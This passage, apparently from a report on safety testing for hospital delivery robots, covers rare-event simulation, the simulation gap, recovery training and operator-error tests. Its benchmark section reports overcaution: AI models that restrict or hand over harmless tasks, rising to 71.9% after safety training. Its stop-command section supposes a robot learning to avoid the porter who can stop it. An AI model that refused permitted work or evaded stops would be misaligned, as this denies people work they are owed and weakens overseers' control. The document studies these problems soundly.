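*Importance sampling* makes failures more common and then corrects for having done so. The testers draw scenarios from a harsher distribution *q* instead of the ordinary distribution *p*₀, perhaps with more people stepping out and more camera errors. Each failure counts only in proportion to how likely its scenario was in ordinary conditions:

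estimated *p* = (1/*N*) × Σ [*p*₀(*X*ᵢ) / *q*(*X*ᵢ)] × *F*(*X*ᵢ)

*X*ᵢ is the scenario in run *i*, and *F*(*X*ᵢ) is 1 if the robot fails in it and 0 otherwise. Suppose the harsher distribution makes every failure 10,000 times as likely, so that failures occur once in 100 runs. Each failure has a weight of 1/10,000. About 100 of 10,000 runs would end in failure, and the estimate would be 100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000, or one in a million. The relative error is again about 10%, because the testers have seen as many failures as in the 100 million ordinary runs.

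In practice, the weights differ between runs. Suppose 99 of the 100 failures have a weight of 1/10,000, but the other comes from a scenario that the harsher distribution made only 100 times as likely, so its weight is 1/100. That single run almost doubles the estimate, to 1.99 in a million. If it hadn't occurred, the testers would have had no sign that the estimate was missing anything.

An ideal distribution would produce only failures, in their natural proportions, but nobody can construct it without already knowing the probability of failure. The distribution used in its place has to cover every distinct way of failing. A sampler that has learned to produce collisions at corners, for example, may almost never produce falls on the stairs. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) tries to address this problem.

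O'Kelly and colleagues tried to learn a good distribution of scenarios for a simulated stretch of Interstate 80 in California. They tested one car and trained five others to imitate human drivers in public traffic recordings. Their program ran a batch of scenarios, shifted the distribution towards the most dangerous ones, and repeated the process. It came to favour scenarios in which the other cars boxed in the test car and those behind it were 20% faster.

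This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling, far below the 10,000-fold gain in the example. For the rarest events reported, 100,000 ordinary runs gave a standard error of 14 in a million, and importance sampling reduced it to 9 in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about 2.5 times as many runs to match that. Learning the distribution took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, so the method saves effort only if testers can reuse the distribution or learn it with fewer runs. For a second driving policy, which used a camera, 20 rounds of 1,000 runs were enough.

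The definition of danger also influenced the results. O'Kelly and colleagues measured the time to collision from the centre of the test car, which made sideswipes score as more dangerous than head-on or rear-end crashes, and their search found many sideswipes. Similarly, a hospital that measures danger only by distance could find many cases where a robot scrapes a bed frame but few where it breaks someone's hip.

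*Multilevel splitting* avoids reweighting by dividing a rare event into stages. Testers might estimate how often the robot comes within a metre of a patient, then how often those runs come within half a metre, and so on until contact. If there are six stages and the chance of reaching each from the one before is 1 in 10, the chance of contact is 1 in a million. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) reports that a method of this kind outperformed both ordinary and importance sampling on several driving rules.

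All these estimates depend on the ordinary distribution *p*₀. If visitors step out ten times as often as the simulator assumes, accidents that begin that way are about ten times as common as estimated, and adding more runs does not correct the error.

### Learning to recover from simulated failures

Finding failures is most useful if engineers can repair them. In *Efficient Recovery Learning using Model Predictive Meta-Reasoning*, Vats, Likhachev and Kroemer (2022) found and repaired failures in a robot arm that opens doors. The arm had three skills: grasping the handle, turning it and pulling the door. These worked reliably when the arm knew exactly where the handle was.

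In simulation, Vats and colleagues gave the arm a slightly wrong handle position, with a typical error of 2 centimetres in each direction. A thousand attempts produced 1,400 failure states, which a program sorted into six groups. In some groups the arm had missed the handle, and in others it had slipped while pulling. From each group, the arm could try to return to the start of any of its three skills or to open the door directly, which made 24 possible recoveries to learn. The training program concentrated on the recoveries that seemed likely to improve the results most.

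| Test | Doors opened without recoveries | Doors opened with recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 71% | 92.4% |
| Real robot, handle used in training | 15 of 20 (75%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Real robot, four new handles | 27 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Real robot, full-sized door | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Simple recovery rules did much worse in simulation. Retrying the failed step succeeded 66.9% of the time, and going back to the start 73.6%. A robot that has half-turned a handle, for example, may need a new grip more than another attempt.

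The real trials are encouraging but few. Even if the recoveries made no difference, an improvement from 15 to at least 18 successes in 20 would occur by chance about one time in five. All the real trials together are stronger evidence, with 57 successes in 70 with the recoveries and 45 in 70 without them. But success did not improve on one new handle, and the arm still failed half the time on the full-sized door, which had a slippery cylindrical handle. The researchers also gave the real robot the exact position of the handle after its first action, information it might not have in a hospital.

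Engineers must retest a robot after training it on simulated failures. If they train a delivery robot on 50 simulated accidents and it then avoids all 50, it may have learned to avoid only those 50. They need to test it on scenarios they kept out of training and search again for failures, since the retraining may have caused new ones. The held-back scenarios stop being a useful test if the engineers keep adjusting the robot until it passes them.

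### The simulation gap

The *simulation gap* is the difference between how a robot behaves in simulation and in the real world. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to differences in appearance, such as lighting and texture, and to errors in the physics of contact and friction. Learned policies can be sensitive to both. For example, a robot that has only seen matt floors might misinterpret the camera image of a shiny one.

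Running more simulations doesn't make the simulator more accurate. If it gives every floor too much grip, every run contains the same error, and ten million runs will only give a more precise estimate of how the robot performs on floors with more grip than real ones.

The gap between simulation and reality can also hide a hazard completely. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) trained a driving agent on a simulated three-lane highway with cars and trucks but no ambulances. The agent's inputs could represent ambulances, but since none ever appeared, it learned to ignore that part of the input. It drove as well as possible in the simulator, so its score did not reveal the mistakes it would make near a real ambulance. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call such regions of systematic error *blind spots*.

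A hospital simulator might contain drip stands but not the tubes that connect them to patients. A robot trained there could learn that it is safe to pass between a drip stand and a patient. Searching that simulator for failures wouldn't reveal the danger, because it has no tubes for the robot to catch on.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues used human behaviour to find what the simulator had left out. Their program compared the agent's choices with demonstrations by a simulated human driver. Where the two differed, it checked whether the human was responding to something the agent ignored and, if so, marked the situation as a probable blind spot and gave the human control. In the driving simulation and a game of catching fruit, this did almost as well as the best possible way of sharing control.

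A fully autonomous robot has nobody to hand control to, but a hospital could use the same comparison to improve its simulator before releasing the robot. If porters always walk around the patient's side of a drip stand and the robot doesn't, the testers should find out why. The method assumes that the robot can sense something related to the hazard, but *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”* (Matheson, 2019) describes a car whose sensors can't distinguish an ambulance from a large white car.

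Such a car gets contradictory feedback, because the same action is acceptable next to a white car but wrong next to an ambulance. If the action is acceptable nine times out of ten, a majority vote labels the situation safe. An earlier method from the same group could still label it a blind spot by estimating how reliable the feedback was. That approach is right for drastic mistakes, since most encounters with a hazard may end well.

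### How well simulations predict real results

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends judging a simulator by paired trials in simulation and reality, not by how realistic it looks. Researchers usually test several policies in both and calculate the correlation *r* between the simulated and real success rates, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. They may also calculate the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, they find the other policies that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it and take the largest difference in real success rate. They then average these differences across all policies. A perfect ranking scores 0.

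A simulator can score perfectly on both measures and still predict success rates badly. Suppose it predicts rates of 10%, 20% and 30% for three policies whose real rates are 70%, 80% and 90%. The correlation is 1 and the rank violation is 0, but every prediction is 60 percentage points too low. The ranking may be enough for a developer choosing between policies, but a hospital with a harm limit needs to know the actual rate.

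Many recent simulators rank policies well. *DREAM* (2026), which reconstructs real scenes, reached correlations with real results of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks and made no ranking errors, but it underestimated real success. *WorldComposer* (2026) reached a correlation of 0.91 over three tasks, and its simulated success rates were also close to the real ones. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reached 0.96 when compared with 752 real attempts at picking up objects. Its results for opening and closing things were less certain because there were fewer real trials.

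*PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) reports much weaker agreement between real and simulated results. It covers nine policies scored on both the real and simulated parts of the RoboDojo benchmark. The policy InternVLA-A1 came second on real robots but tied for seventh in simulation, and the rank correlation across all nine works out at about 0.58. The simulation gap may not explain all of the disagreement, because the two parts test different abilities. Success was also rare. The percentages match 170 real attempts for most policies, so InternVLA-A1 came second with only 8 successes.

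### Simulators that learn from video

Engineers traditionally build a simulator from equations of motion and models of each object. A learned simulator instead predicts what the robot's cameras will see next. For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind further trained Veo 2, a video-generating model, on robot data. Given a camera image and the robot's planned movements, the model generates the next images from four viewpoints. The policy responds to those images with new movements, and the cycle repeats.

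DeepMind checked the simulator against more than 1,600 real trials with eight versions of a robot policy. The simulator ranked the versions accurately in familiar scenes but underestimated their success rates. The team also edited the starting images to add unfamiliar objects, toys or backgrounds, then built the same scenes in the real world. The simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce success most and extra toys least.

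The same editing let the team look for dangerous behaviour without endangering anyone. The simulated robot touched a person's hand near a red block when told to grab the block quickly. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still inside, which could have broken the screen. The real robot did the same things when the team recreated these scenes with props. This is good evidence that such a simulator can find real hazards, but the report gives no figure for how often it misses them.

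A simulator that underestimates how often a robot succeeds can still underestimate how often it causes harm. It could wrongly show the robot dropping blocks, yet fail to show it crushing a finger. DeepMind's simulator had trouble with contact, especially with small objects, and many of the worst accidents involve contact. It also sometimes made objects appear from nowhere. Its runs lasted eight seconds, while a delivery takes minutes, and people had to score the videos.

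Later work has made learned simulators faster and tested them on more tasks. *RoboWorld* (2026) evaluated eight policies using the equivalent of 100 hours of computing on one advanced chip. Its ranking closely matched a real-world leaderboard, and the match improved as the number of trials grew. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations between simulated and real results on four tasks, though its scores remained biased. Each comparison used 20 starting positions from the range the simulator had trained on, so it did not test unfamiliar situations.

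Waymo (2026) introduced a much larger learned simulator in February, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. The Waymo World Model generates both camera images and lidar, the laser distance measurements that the cars rely on. Engineers can change the road layout, the weather or the behaviour of other drivers. They can also replay a recorded drive to see what would have happened if the car had acted differently.

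Because Genie 3 learned from an enormous variety of videos, the Waymo model can simulate events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. This may reduce the number of blind spots, although engineers still have to think of the events to simulate. Waymo says its software has driven billions of miles in virtual worlds, compared with nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads. But it published no figures on how well the new model predicts what happens on real roads, and a simulated elephant that looks realistic may not move as a real one would.

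### Correcting simulation with real trials

A small number of real trials can correct a large number of simulated ones. Badithela and colleagues run a policy in *n* real scenes and in simulated copies of them, then in *N* further simulated scenes. In its simplest form, their estimate of real performance is:

average of *N* simulated results + average of *n* differences (real result − simulated result)

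Suppose the robot completes 80% of 1,000 simulated deliveries. The testers then run 50 more deliveries both in simulation and in reality, and the robot completes 41 in simulation and 36 in reality. The simulator overestimates success by 5 in 50, or 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 70%. Badithela and colleagues also calculate a confidence interval, a range that contains the true average with a chosen probability. The interval is valid even if the simulator is poor, provided that the conditions in the real tests are a random sample of those the robot will face.

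On tasks with a robot arm, simulation reduced the number of real trials needed for a given precision by only 20% to 25%, and it gave no benefit when the gap between simulation and reality was too large. The method works best when the simulated and real robots fail in the same scenes, because the correction then varies little from one scene to the next.

The correction will usually fail for drastic mistakes, because they are too rare to show up in the real trials. Suppose the simulator puts the chance of harm at one in a million, but the true chance is one in a thousand. There is a 95% chance that 50 real trials would include no harm. In that case, the correction would probably be zero, and the estimate would stay about a thousand times too low. The confidence interval would reflect the uncertainty better, because 50 harmless trials can't rule out a harm rate of several per cent.

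### What simulation cannot show

No number of simulated runs can establish that the list of hazards is complete or that the simulator's probabilities are right. The hospital can check some of those probabilities by counting how often visitors step out from behind beds, but it can't do this for events that have never happened there.

People may also behave differently once the robot arrives. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that recordings of human traffic don't show how drivers interact with autonomous cars. In a hospital, children may start jumping in front of the robot to make it stop, and a simulator based on recordings made before it arrived would not include this.

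Long periods without supervision are another gap in the evidence. A simulated robot can start every run with clean cameras and a full battery, while a real one may start its thousandth trip with a smeared lens and a worn wheel. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, a survey from November 2026, found no evidence in the research it covered of robots working unattended for sustained periods across a broad, validated domain. A simulator may also leave out mistakes by whoever commands the robot, even if its patients, floors and sensors are realistic.

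## Adding deliberate operator errors to the simulation

Many robots learn by copying skilled operators, which engineers call *imitation learning*. In its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, a technician might steer the delivery robot down the middle of a corridor fifty times, and a program then trains a policy to choose the same actions when the cameras show the same things. A skilled technician rarely lets the robot drift towards a wall, so the recordings contain almost no examples of what to do when it is about to scrape one.

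In training, deliberate operator errors can give the robot examples of how to recover from a mistake. They can also be used in testing to show how the robot responds when its operator gets something wrong.

### How one mistake leads to others

Suppose a delivery takes 100 steps, and the robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake on each step while it is on the technician's usual path. If it recovers at once from every mistake, it makes 0.1 mistakes per delivery on average. If it never recovers, every step after the first mistake is also a mistake, and the average is about 4.9. For a 200-step delivery, the averages are 0.2 and 18.8, so doubling the length doubles the average number of mistakes with recovery and nearly quadruples it without.

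Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this *compounding error* can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as:

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + *T*²ε

J is the total cost of a task with *T* steps, each costing at most 1. π is the robot's policy and π\* is the demonstrator's. ε is the chance that their actions differ in a situation the demonstrator meets. For the 100-step delivery, *T*²ε is 100² × 0.001, or 10. A policy can therefore match 99.9% of the technician's recorded actions and still do badly when it controls the robot.

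*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if the robot can consult the expert while it learns.

The limit on the extra cost is much lower when mistakes are easy to undo. Suppose a wrong action adds at most *u* to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately. The extra cost is then at most *uT*ε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the robot itself reaches. If *u* is 3, the limit for the 100-step delivery falls from 10 to 0.3. To keep the error rate low in those situations, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, in which the robot drives and an expert marks what they would have done in each situation it reaches. A program retrains the policy on all the examples so far, and the cycle repeats.

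Robots usually choose from a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles, and errors can then grow even faster. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that they can grow exponentially. If each step multiplied the robot's distance from the technician's path by 1.1, an error of 1 millimetre would become 12 centimetres after 50 steps and almost 14 metres after 100.

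This can happen even when the machine is stable, meaning that small disturbances die out by themselves, if the learned policy is smooth and deterministic. If the machine may be unstable, like a two-wheeled robot that has to balance, no method that learns only from expert demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case. But Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain behaviour cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, which is a good reason to disturb the demonstrator on purpose.

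### Teaching recovery

Engineers met this problem in one of the first self-driving vehicles, a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. ALVINN, a small neural network, learned to steer the van after about five minutes of watching a person drive. Pomerleau pointed out in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that people keep to the centre of the road, so the network would never see how to get back there.

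Pomerleau's program shifted each camera image sideways in steps of 0.25 metres, up to 1.75 metres to the left and right, as if the van were out of position. It then corrected the steering direction to match each shifted image. This gave the network examples of recovery without anyone having to drive badly. The trained network drove the van at up to 20 miles per hour, the vehicle's top speed.

Training on far more data did not remove the problem. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving network at Waymo on 30 million examples, equivalent to about 60 days of continuous driving. When trained only to imitate the drivers, the network got stuck behind cars parked on narrow streets or hit them.

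Bansal and colleagues trained a network that drove a real car, adding altered versions of the recorded drives to its training data. Their program moved the car up to half a metre in each direction at the midpoint of a drive, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original end point. To keep the network from learning to swerve, they gave these examples a tenth of the weight of real ones. They also let some altered paths run into other cars or off the road, and penalised both in training.

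The expert drivers' recordings also contained a misleading clue. A car about to stop at a stop sign is already slowing down, so a network given the car's recent motion may learn to stop only when the car is already slowing. When driving on its own, such a network would never begin to slow. Bansal and colleagues hid the past motion in half of the training examples, which forced the network to use other clues, such as the sign.

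Altering a recording works only if a program can calculate the right correction. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017), published a year earlier, relies on the demonstrator to make the correction. The method disturbs the robot while a person is controlling it, but records the action the person intended. Suppose the technician steers 5 degrees to the left and the program adds 2 degrees to the right. The robot turns 3 degrees to the left, but the program records 5. The robot is now slightly off course, so the technician steers back, and the recording gains an example of recovery. The policy doesn't learn the added error because the program doesn't record it.

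DART also adjusts the disturbances to resemble the mistakes the robot is likely to make. After each batch of demonstrations, it trains a policy, measures how that policy's actions differ from the demonstrator's, and bases the next disturbances on the differences.

On a simulated walking humanoid, the disturbances reduced the demonstrator's reward by only 5%, while the half-trained policies that DAgger ran earned 80% less than the demonstrator. When four people taught a real Toyota robot to reach a target by pushing objects aside, DART gave results 62% better on average than behaviour cloning. A Robohub article, also titled *DART* (Laskey, Lee and Goldberg, 2017), described a robot that learned to make a bed from 50 demonstrations. When there were unfamiliar objects on the bed, the robot covered 97% of the area with the sheet, compared with 63% for behaviour cloning.

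These experiments were small, and none measured harm. The theory behind DART also assumes that the disturbances don't affect the demonstrator's choices, and Laskey and colleagues admit that this may not hold for people.

Correcting the robot afterwards, as in DAgger, is also difficult for people. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) had ten people teach a robot to separate one object from a cluster. After 60 runs, robots that had learned from ordinary demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 40% for those that had learned from corrections. The people giving corrections had to say what the robot should have done without seeing the effects of their corrections, which were often inconsistent.

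The same study also gives a reason not to collect recovery examples. In a simulated grid, corrections helped a simple model a great deal but gave no advantage to a model flexible enough to copy the demonstrator almost perfectly. Such a model doesn't need to learn how to return to the path because it never leaves it. ChauffeurNet's 30 million examples suggest that real streets are too varied for such accurate copying, and a hospital with a strict harm limit can't count on it.

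### Recovery training in 2025 and 2026

More recent theory supports a simpler version of DART. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues added random disturbances of a fixed size, recorded the intended actions, and mixed these runs with undisturbed ones. They proved that this keeps errors from growing exponentially, even in unstable machines, if the machine and the demonstrator behave smoothly and the demonstrator can recover from small disturbances. The method needs only one round of data collection, and the robot never has to run a half-trained policy.

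The undisturbed runs are necessary because a policy trained only on disturbed runs will still make some errors, no matter how closely it fits them. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger and DART sometimes did worse than training with these simple random disturbances, because DAgger's early policies performed poorly or DART shaped its disturbances too aggressively.

Zhang and colleagues also explain why *action chunking* works, in which a robot carries out a short sequence of actions before it looks again. Chunking prevents errors from growing exponentially without changing the demonstrations, but only if the machine is stable by itself, as a robot arm usually is when a low-level controller holds it in position. Chunking also delays the robot's reactions. A delivery robot that moves at 1.5 metres per second and commits to 0.8 seconds of actions travels 1.2 metres before its policy can respond to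 a child, so it would need a separate brake that can interrupt the sequence.

Human corrections are also still used. When a person takes over from the robot during the training of π∗0.6, the laundry-folding model, the process resembles DAgger, except that the person sees the effect of each correction.

### Testing the robot with an operator's mistakes

A robot that recovers well from its own mistakes may still carry out a foolish command. To test for this, the hospital can list the mistakes its staff might make and add each one to simulated deliveries that would otherwise go well.

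| Mistake | Example | When to introduce it | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | A pharmacist sends ward 5's insulin to ward 6 | Before departure, and again on the way | Ask, and keep the drawer locked |
| Omitted step | A nurse leaves the drug drawer open | As the robot receives the command to leave | Stay put until someone closes it |
| Wrong mode | A technician leaves the robot in its faster night mode at visiting time | Before people appear, and while they are close | Limit its speed |
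| Late takeover | A technician takes control after the robot has begun to brake for a patient | At each tenth of a second during braking | Keep braking |
| Needless takeover | A technician takes control as the robot passes a bed safely, and steers towards the bed | At several points along the bed | Comply, but limit speed near the bed |
| Faulty set-up | A technician loads a map from before building work opened up a stairwell | Before the first trip | Stop where the map and the sensors disagree |

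For each run, the testers record whether the robot complied, asked, limited the action or stopped, and whether the simulated result was a drastic mistake. The right response depends on what is at stake. If an operator sends clean towels to the wrong ward, the robot can deliver them, and stopping would waste time.

When an operator makes a mistake can matter as much as which mistake it is. A five-minute delivery lasts 300 seconds, so testing each of ten mistakes at every second takes 3,000 runs. Testing every pair of these timed mistakes takes about 4.5 million. The testers could instead use an automated search like adaptive stress testing and include the operator's mistakes among the disturbances it searches over.

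Every run with a deliberate operator error also needs a matching run in which the same command is correct. Otherwise, a robot that questioned every command would pass.

The robot cannot tell some twin scenarios apart. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) uses a formal model in which an agent, human or machine, can distinguish two situations only if its information differs between them. If the robot can't read prescriptions, insulin for ward 6 looks the same whether or not a patient there needs it. More training would not help, so the hospital would have to connect the robot to the prescription records or have a nurse check each label.

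### The Therac-25 accidents

Moses and Shamo apply their model to the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. At least three died. The machine had no learned policy, but one of its faults shows why testers should vary the timing of an operator's mistake.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when the patient was due to receive electrons, then changed it to "e". The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and because of a programming error, the software could miss a correction made during that time. The machine set up its parts for electron treatment but fired a beam at the much higher strength meant for X-rays.

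The screen showed the correct treatment, followed by the message "Malfunction 54". The machine often paused for trivial reasons, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second overdose.

The manufacturer could not reproduce the fault at first. The hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced it by practising until they could make the correction quickly enough. An experienced operator was therefore more likely to cause the accident than a cautious tester. Testers who typed the wrong letter and corrected it after ten seconds would not have found the fault, however many times they repeated the test.

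Moses and Shamo call an operator's knowledge adequate if the operator can always tell when the system is behaving wrongly. The operator in Tyler couldn't, because the screen looked the same as it would have before a normal treatment. Operators can't correct problems they can't see, so a hospital that simulates operator mistakes should also record what the operator's screen would have shown.

The Therac-20, an earlier model, had a similar software fault, but separate hardware prevented the overdose. A delivery robot's backup brake can protect people in the same way if it works independently of the mode the operator selects.

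### How current models respond

In *EmbodiSafety* (November 2026), Cui, Zhao and colleagues measured some of these responses in the AI models that interpret instructions for robots. Their benchmark contains 1,092 single-image tasks and 540 image-sequence tasks. In each task, the model can proceed, refuse, ask for missing information or proceed under stated constraints. In the sequences, it can also recover from a failure by itself or hand over to a person. An answer counts as correct only if the model chooses the right response, identifies the risk and proposes a workable next action.

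Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 16 existing models, with 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences. Most of its errors were overcautious. It never agreed to a harmful request, and it went ahead without a necessary precaution in fewer than 5% of the tasks that needed one. But it did not go straight ahead in 49.2% of the harmless single-image tasks and 42.1% of the harmless sequences. If the delivery robot did the same on 1,000 ordinary jobs a week, the hospital would have more than 400 needless interruptions a week.

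Choosing the right response did not always make the action safe. In sequences that called for constraints, when GPT-6 Astra chose to constrain the action and correctly identified the risk, it still proposed inadequate handling 27.1% of the time. Testers therefore have to check that a robot's proposed limit would prevent the harm before giving it credit.

The models also differed in when they called a person, which matters most for a robot meant to work alone. Claude Opus 5.5 handed over to a person in 22.2% of the failures from which the robot could have recovered. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a smaller open model, made the opposite error, attempting its own recovery in 84.9% of the cases that needed a human.

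The benchmark covers only part of the operator-error test. It includes harmful and ambiguous instructions, but its six responses do not include obeying an operator's command to stop. The models also judged artificial images and described what they would do, without controlling a robot. Cui and colleagues used generated video because staging many of the hazards would have been dangerous.

### Whether invented errors resemble real ones

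Both uses of deliberate error face the objection that people don't make mistakes the way a program does. DART's disturbances are random at each step, but a nurse who wrongly thinks the robot is on the fourth floor will give a series of commands that would make sense there. Laskey, Lee and Goldberg planned to study disturbances with more structure over time, but they wanted to imitate the robot's errors, not the operator's.

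The objection is weak against recovery training because, in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the disturbances don't have to look like real mistakes. The robot magnifies random pushes and its own mistakes in the same directions, so random pushes produce examples where those examples are most useful.

The operator-error test has a serious weakness, because a robot may pass every invented case and fail on one that nobody thought of. The Therac-25's manufacturer could not at first reproduce the operator's typing, even though it had the machine and knew about the accident. Hospitals can reduce the problem by taking cases from incident reports and by having porters and nurses use the real control screen, in a hurry, to command a simulated robot. Hospitals would then find slips that an engineer wouldn't invent, though they would probably still miss very rare mistakes.

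The objection also matters less when the robot fails. If somebody could plausibly make an invented mistake that leads to a simulated injury, the hospital has found a danger, even if it doesn't know how often the mistake would occur.

### Doubting a command and accepting a stop

A more serious objection is that a robot trained to doubt its operator may resist the operator when the operator is right. Cui and colleagues' results give some support to this worry. They trained two small models on 40,000 examples of safe decisions and tested them before and after. On the sequences, the results were:

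| Model | Harmful requests accepted | Necessary precautions omitted | Harmless tasks restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B before training | 78.5% | 75.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B after training | 0% | 0% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B before training | 13.9% | 23.2% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after training | 0% | 0% | 71.9% |

Training eliminated the most dangerous responses, but both models then restricted most of the harmless tasks. The percentages match 41 out of only 57 such tasks, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the increase is large. The 4B model also handed over 55.6% of recoverable failures, up from 7.1%. A robot that had learned to distrust most commands might well treat a correction as another suspicious command, although restricting a harmless task is different from resisting a correction, and nobody tried to correct these models.

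The usual reply is that the robot may question a command or pause before carrying it out, but must always obey a stop. This makes sense because obeying a mistaken stop usually just delays a delivery, while a robot that ignores a correct one may hit a patient whom the porter saw but its cameras missed.

The hospital can test this rule by issuing a stop command at every second of a simulated delivery, including while the robot is asking a question or recovering from an error. The robot in the earlier braking example should stop within 1.05 metres when travelling at 1.5 metres per second on a dry floor. It fails the test if it argues before stopping in even one run, regardless of its average performance.

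The rule can cause harm where standing still is dangerous. A robot that halts in a lift doorway can trap a patient's bed inside, and an arm that loses power while supporting someone may drop them. Engineers already distinguish between cutting a machine's power at once and bringing it to rest under control. "Stop" therefore has to mean reaching a stated safe condition within a stated time, such as clearing the lift door within three seconds. But if the learned policy determines what counts as safe, the robot could finish its delivery instead of stopping. Engineers should build the stopping action into the backup controller, where learning can't change it.

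A robot could also obey every stop and still learn to avoid being stopped. If it earns rewards only for deliveries, each stop reduces its reward, so it may learn to use corridors where the porter with the stop button seldom goes. A test that measures only braking would miss this. The testers would have to compare the robot's routes when that porter is present and absent, and train it so that a stop doesn't reduce its reward.

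The rule also doesn't cover every proper correction. Suppose a porter sees a clear liquid on the floor that the robot can't detect, and tries to steer it along another route. The robot's map shows that route as longer, so it questions the command. The porter can stop the robot, but that leaves it in the corridor with the delivery unfinished. The hospital could let a porter push the stopped robot by hand or drive it slowly, with the backup brake still working. The robot could not refuse to be moved away from danger, though it could still refuse to go faster or enter a forbidden area.

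Under full autonomy, people will still choose the robot's destination, load it and set its mode, but nobody will have the job of stopping it or answering its questions. The robot therefore has to handle mistakes in those tasks safely on its own.

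## Calculating how much trouble-free operation is enough

Once the delivery robots have passed their simulated tests, the hospital can put them to work in real corridors and count the hours they run without a drastic mistake. It should decide in advance how many of those hours will be enough.

### The 3/*n* rule

Suppose drastic mistakes happen independently of each other, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that a fleet works for *n* hours without one is:

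*P*(no drastic mistake) = *e*^(−λ*n*)

This chance is 5% when λ*n* = −ln 0.05, which is about 3, so the rate λ is about 3/*n*. At any higher rate, a clean record of *n* hours would have had less than a 5% chance. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the rate.

If the hospital tolerates one drastic mistake per 100,000 hours, it needs 300,000 hours without one. A fleet of 100 robots working 20 hours a day takes 150 days to reach that total. If one drastic mistake happens during the test, the hospital has to solve *e*^(−λ*n*) × (1 + λ*n*) = 0.05 instead, which gives λ*n* = 4.74, so the test must be longer.

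| Drastic mistakes during the test | Hours needed | Days for 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 150 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 237 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 315 |

The hospital has to choose a row before the test starts. If it plans for 300,000 hours and extends the test only after a mistake, a fleet exactly at the limit gets a second chance to pass. Its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

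The test also fails many good fleets. A fleet that makes drastic mistakes at half the tolerable rate has a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 hours without one. Even a fleet that makes them at a tenth of the tolerable rate has a 26% chance of at least one in that time.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% describes how hard it is for an unsafe system to pass the test. It doesn't mean that the robots have a 95% probability of meeting the limit, because that probability also depends on how plausible it was before the test that they would meet it.

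Adding up the hours of 100 robots assumes that 3,000 hours on each are as informative as 300,000 hours on one. But a wheel that wears out after 5,000 hours would not fail during a 3,000-hour test, and a test from April to August would miss the wet floors of winter.

The hospital also has to decide what counts as a trouble-free hour. If a technician grabs a robot just before it falls down a staircase, nobody gets hurt. When deciding on full autonomy, the hospital should still count this as a drastic mistake by the robot, because it would have fallen if it had been alone.

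### Road deaths and aircraft software

The classic use of this calculation is for road deaths. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show they were as safe as American drivers, who were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Strigini (2021) converts this to 12.5 years of continuous driving for 100 cars at 25 miles an hour.

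Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes much longer if the improvement is modest. For a car that is 20% safer, Kalra and Paddock's method requires about 5 billion miles of driving. Human drivers would cause about 54 deaths over that distance and the safer car about 43. Over a shorter distance, luck could easily explain the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

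Aircraft engineers faced a harder version of this problem in the early 1990s. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

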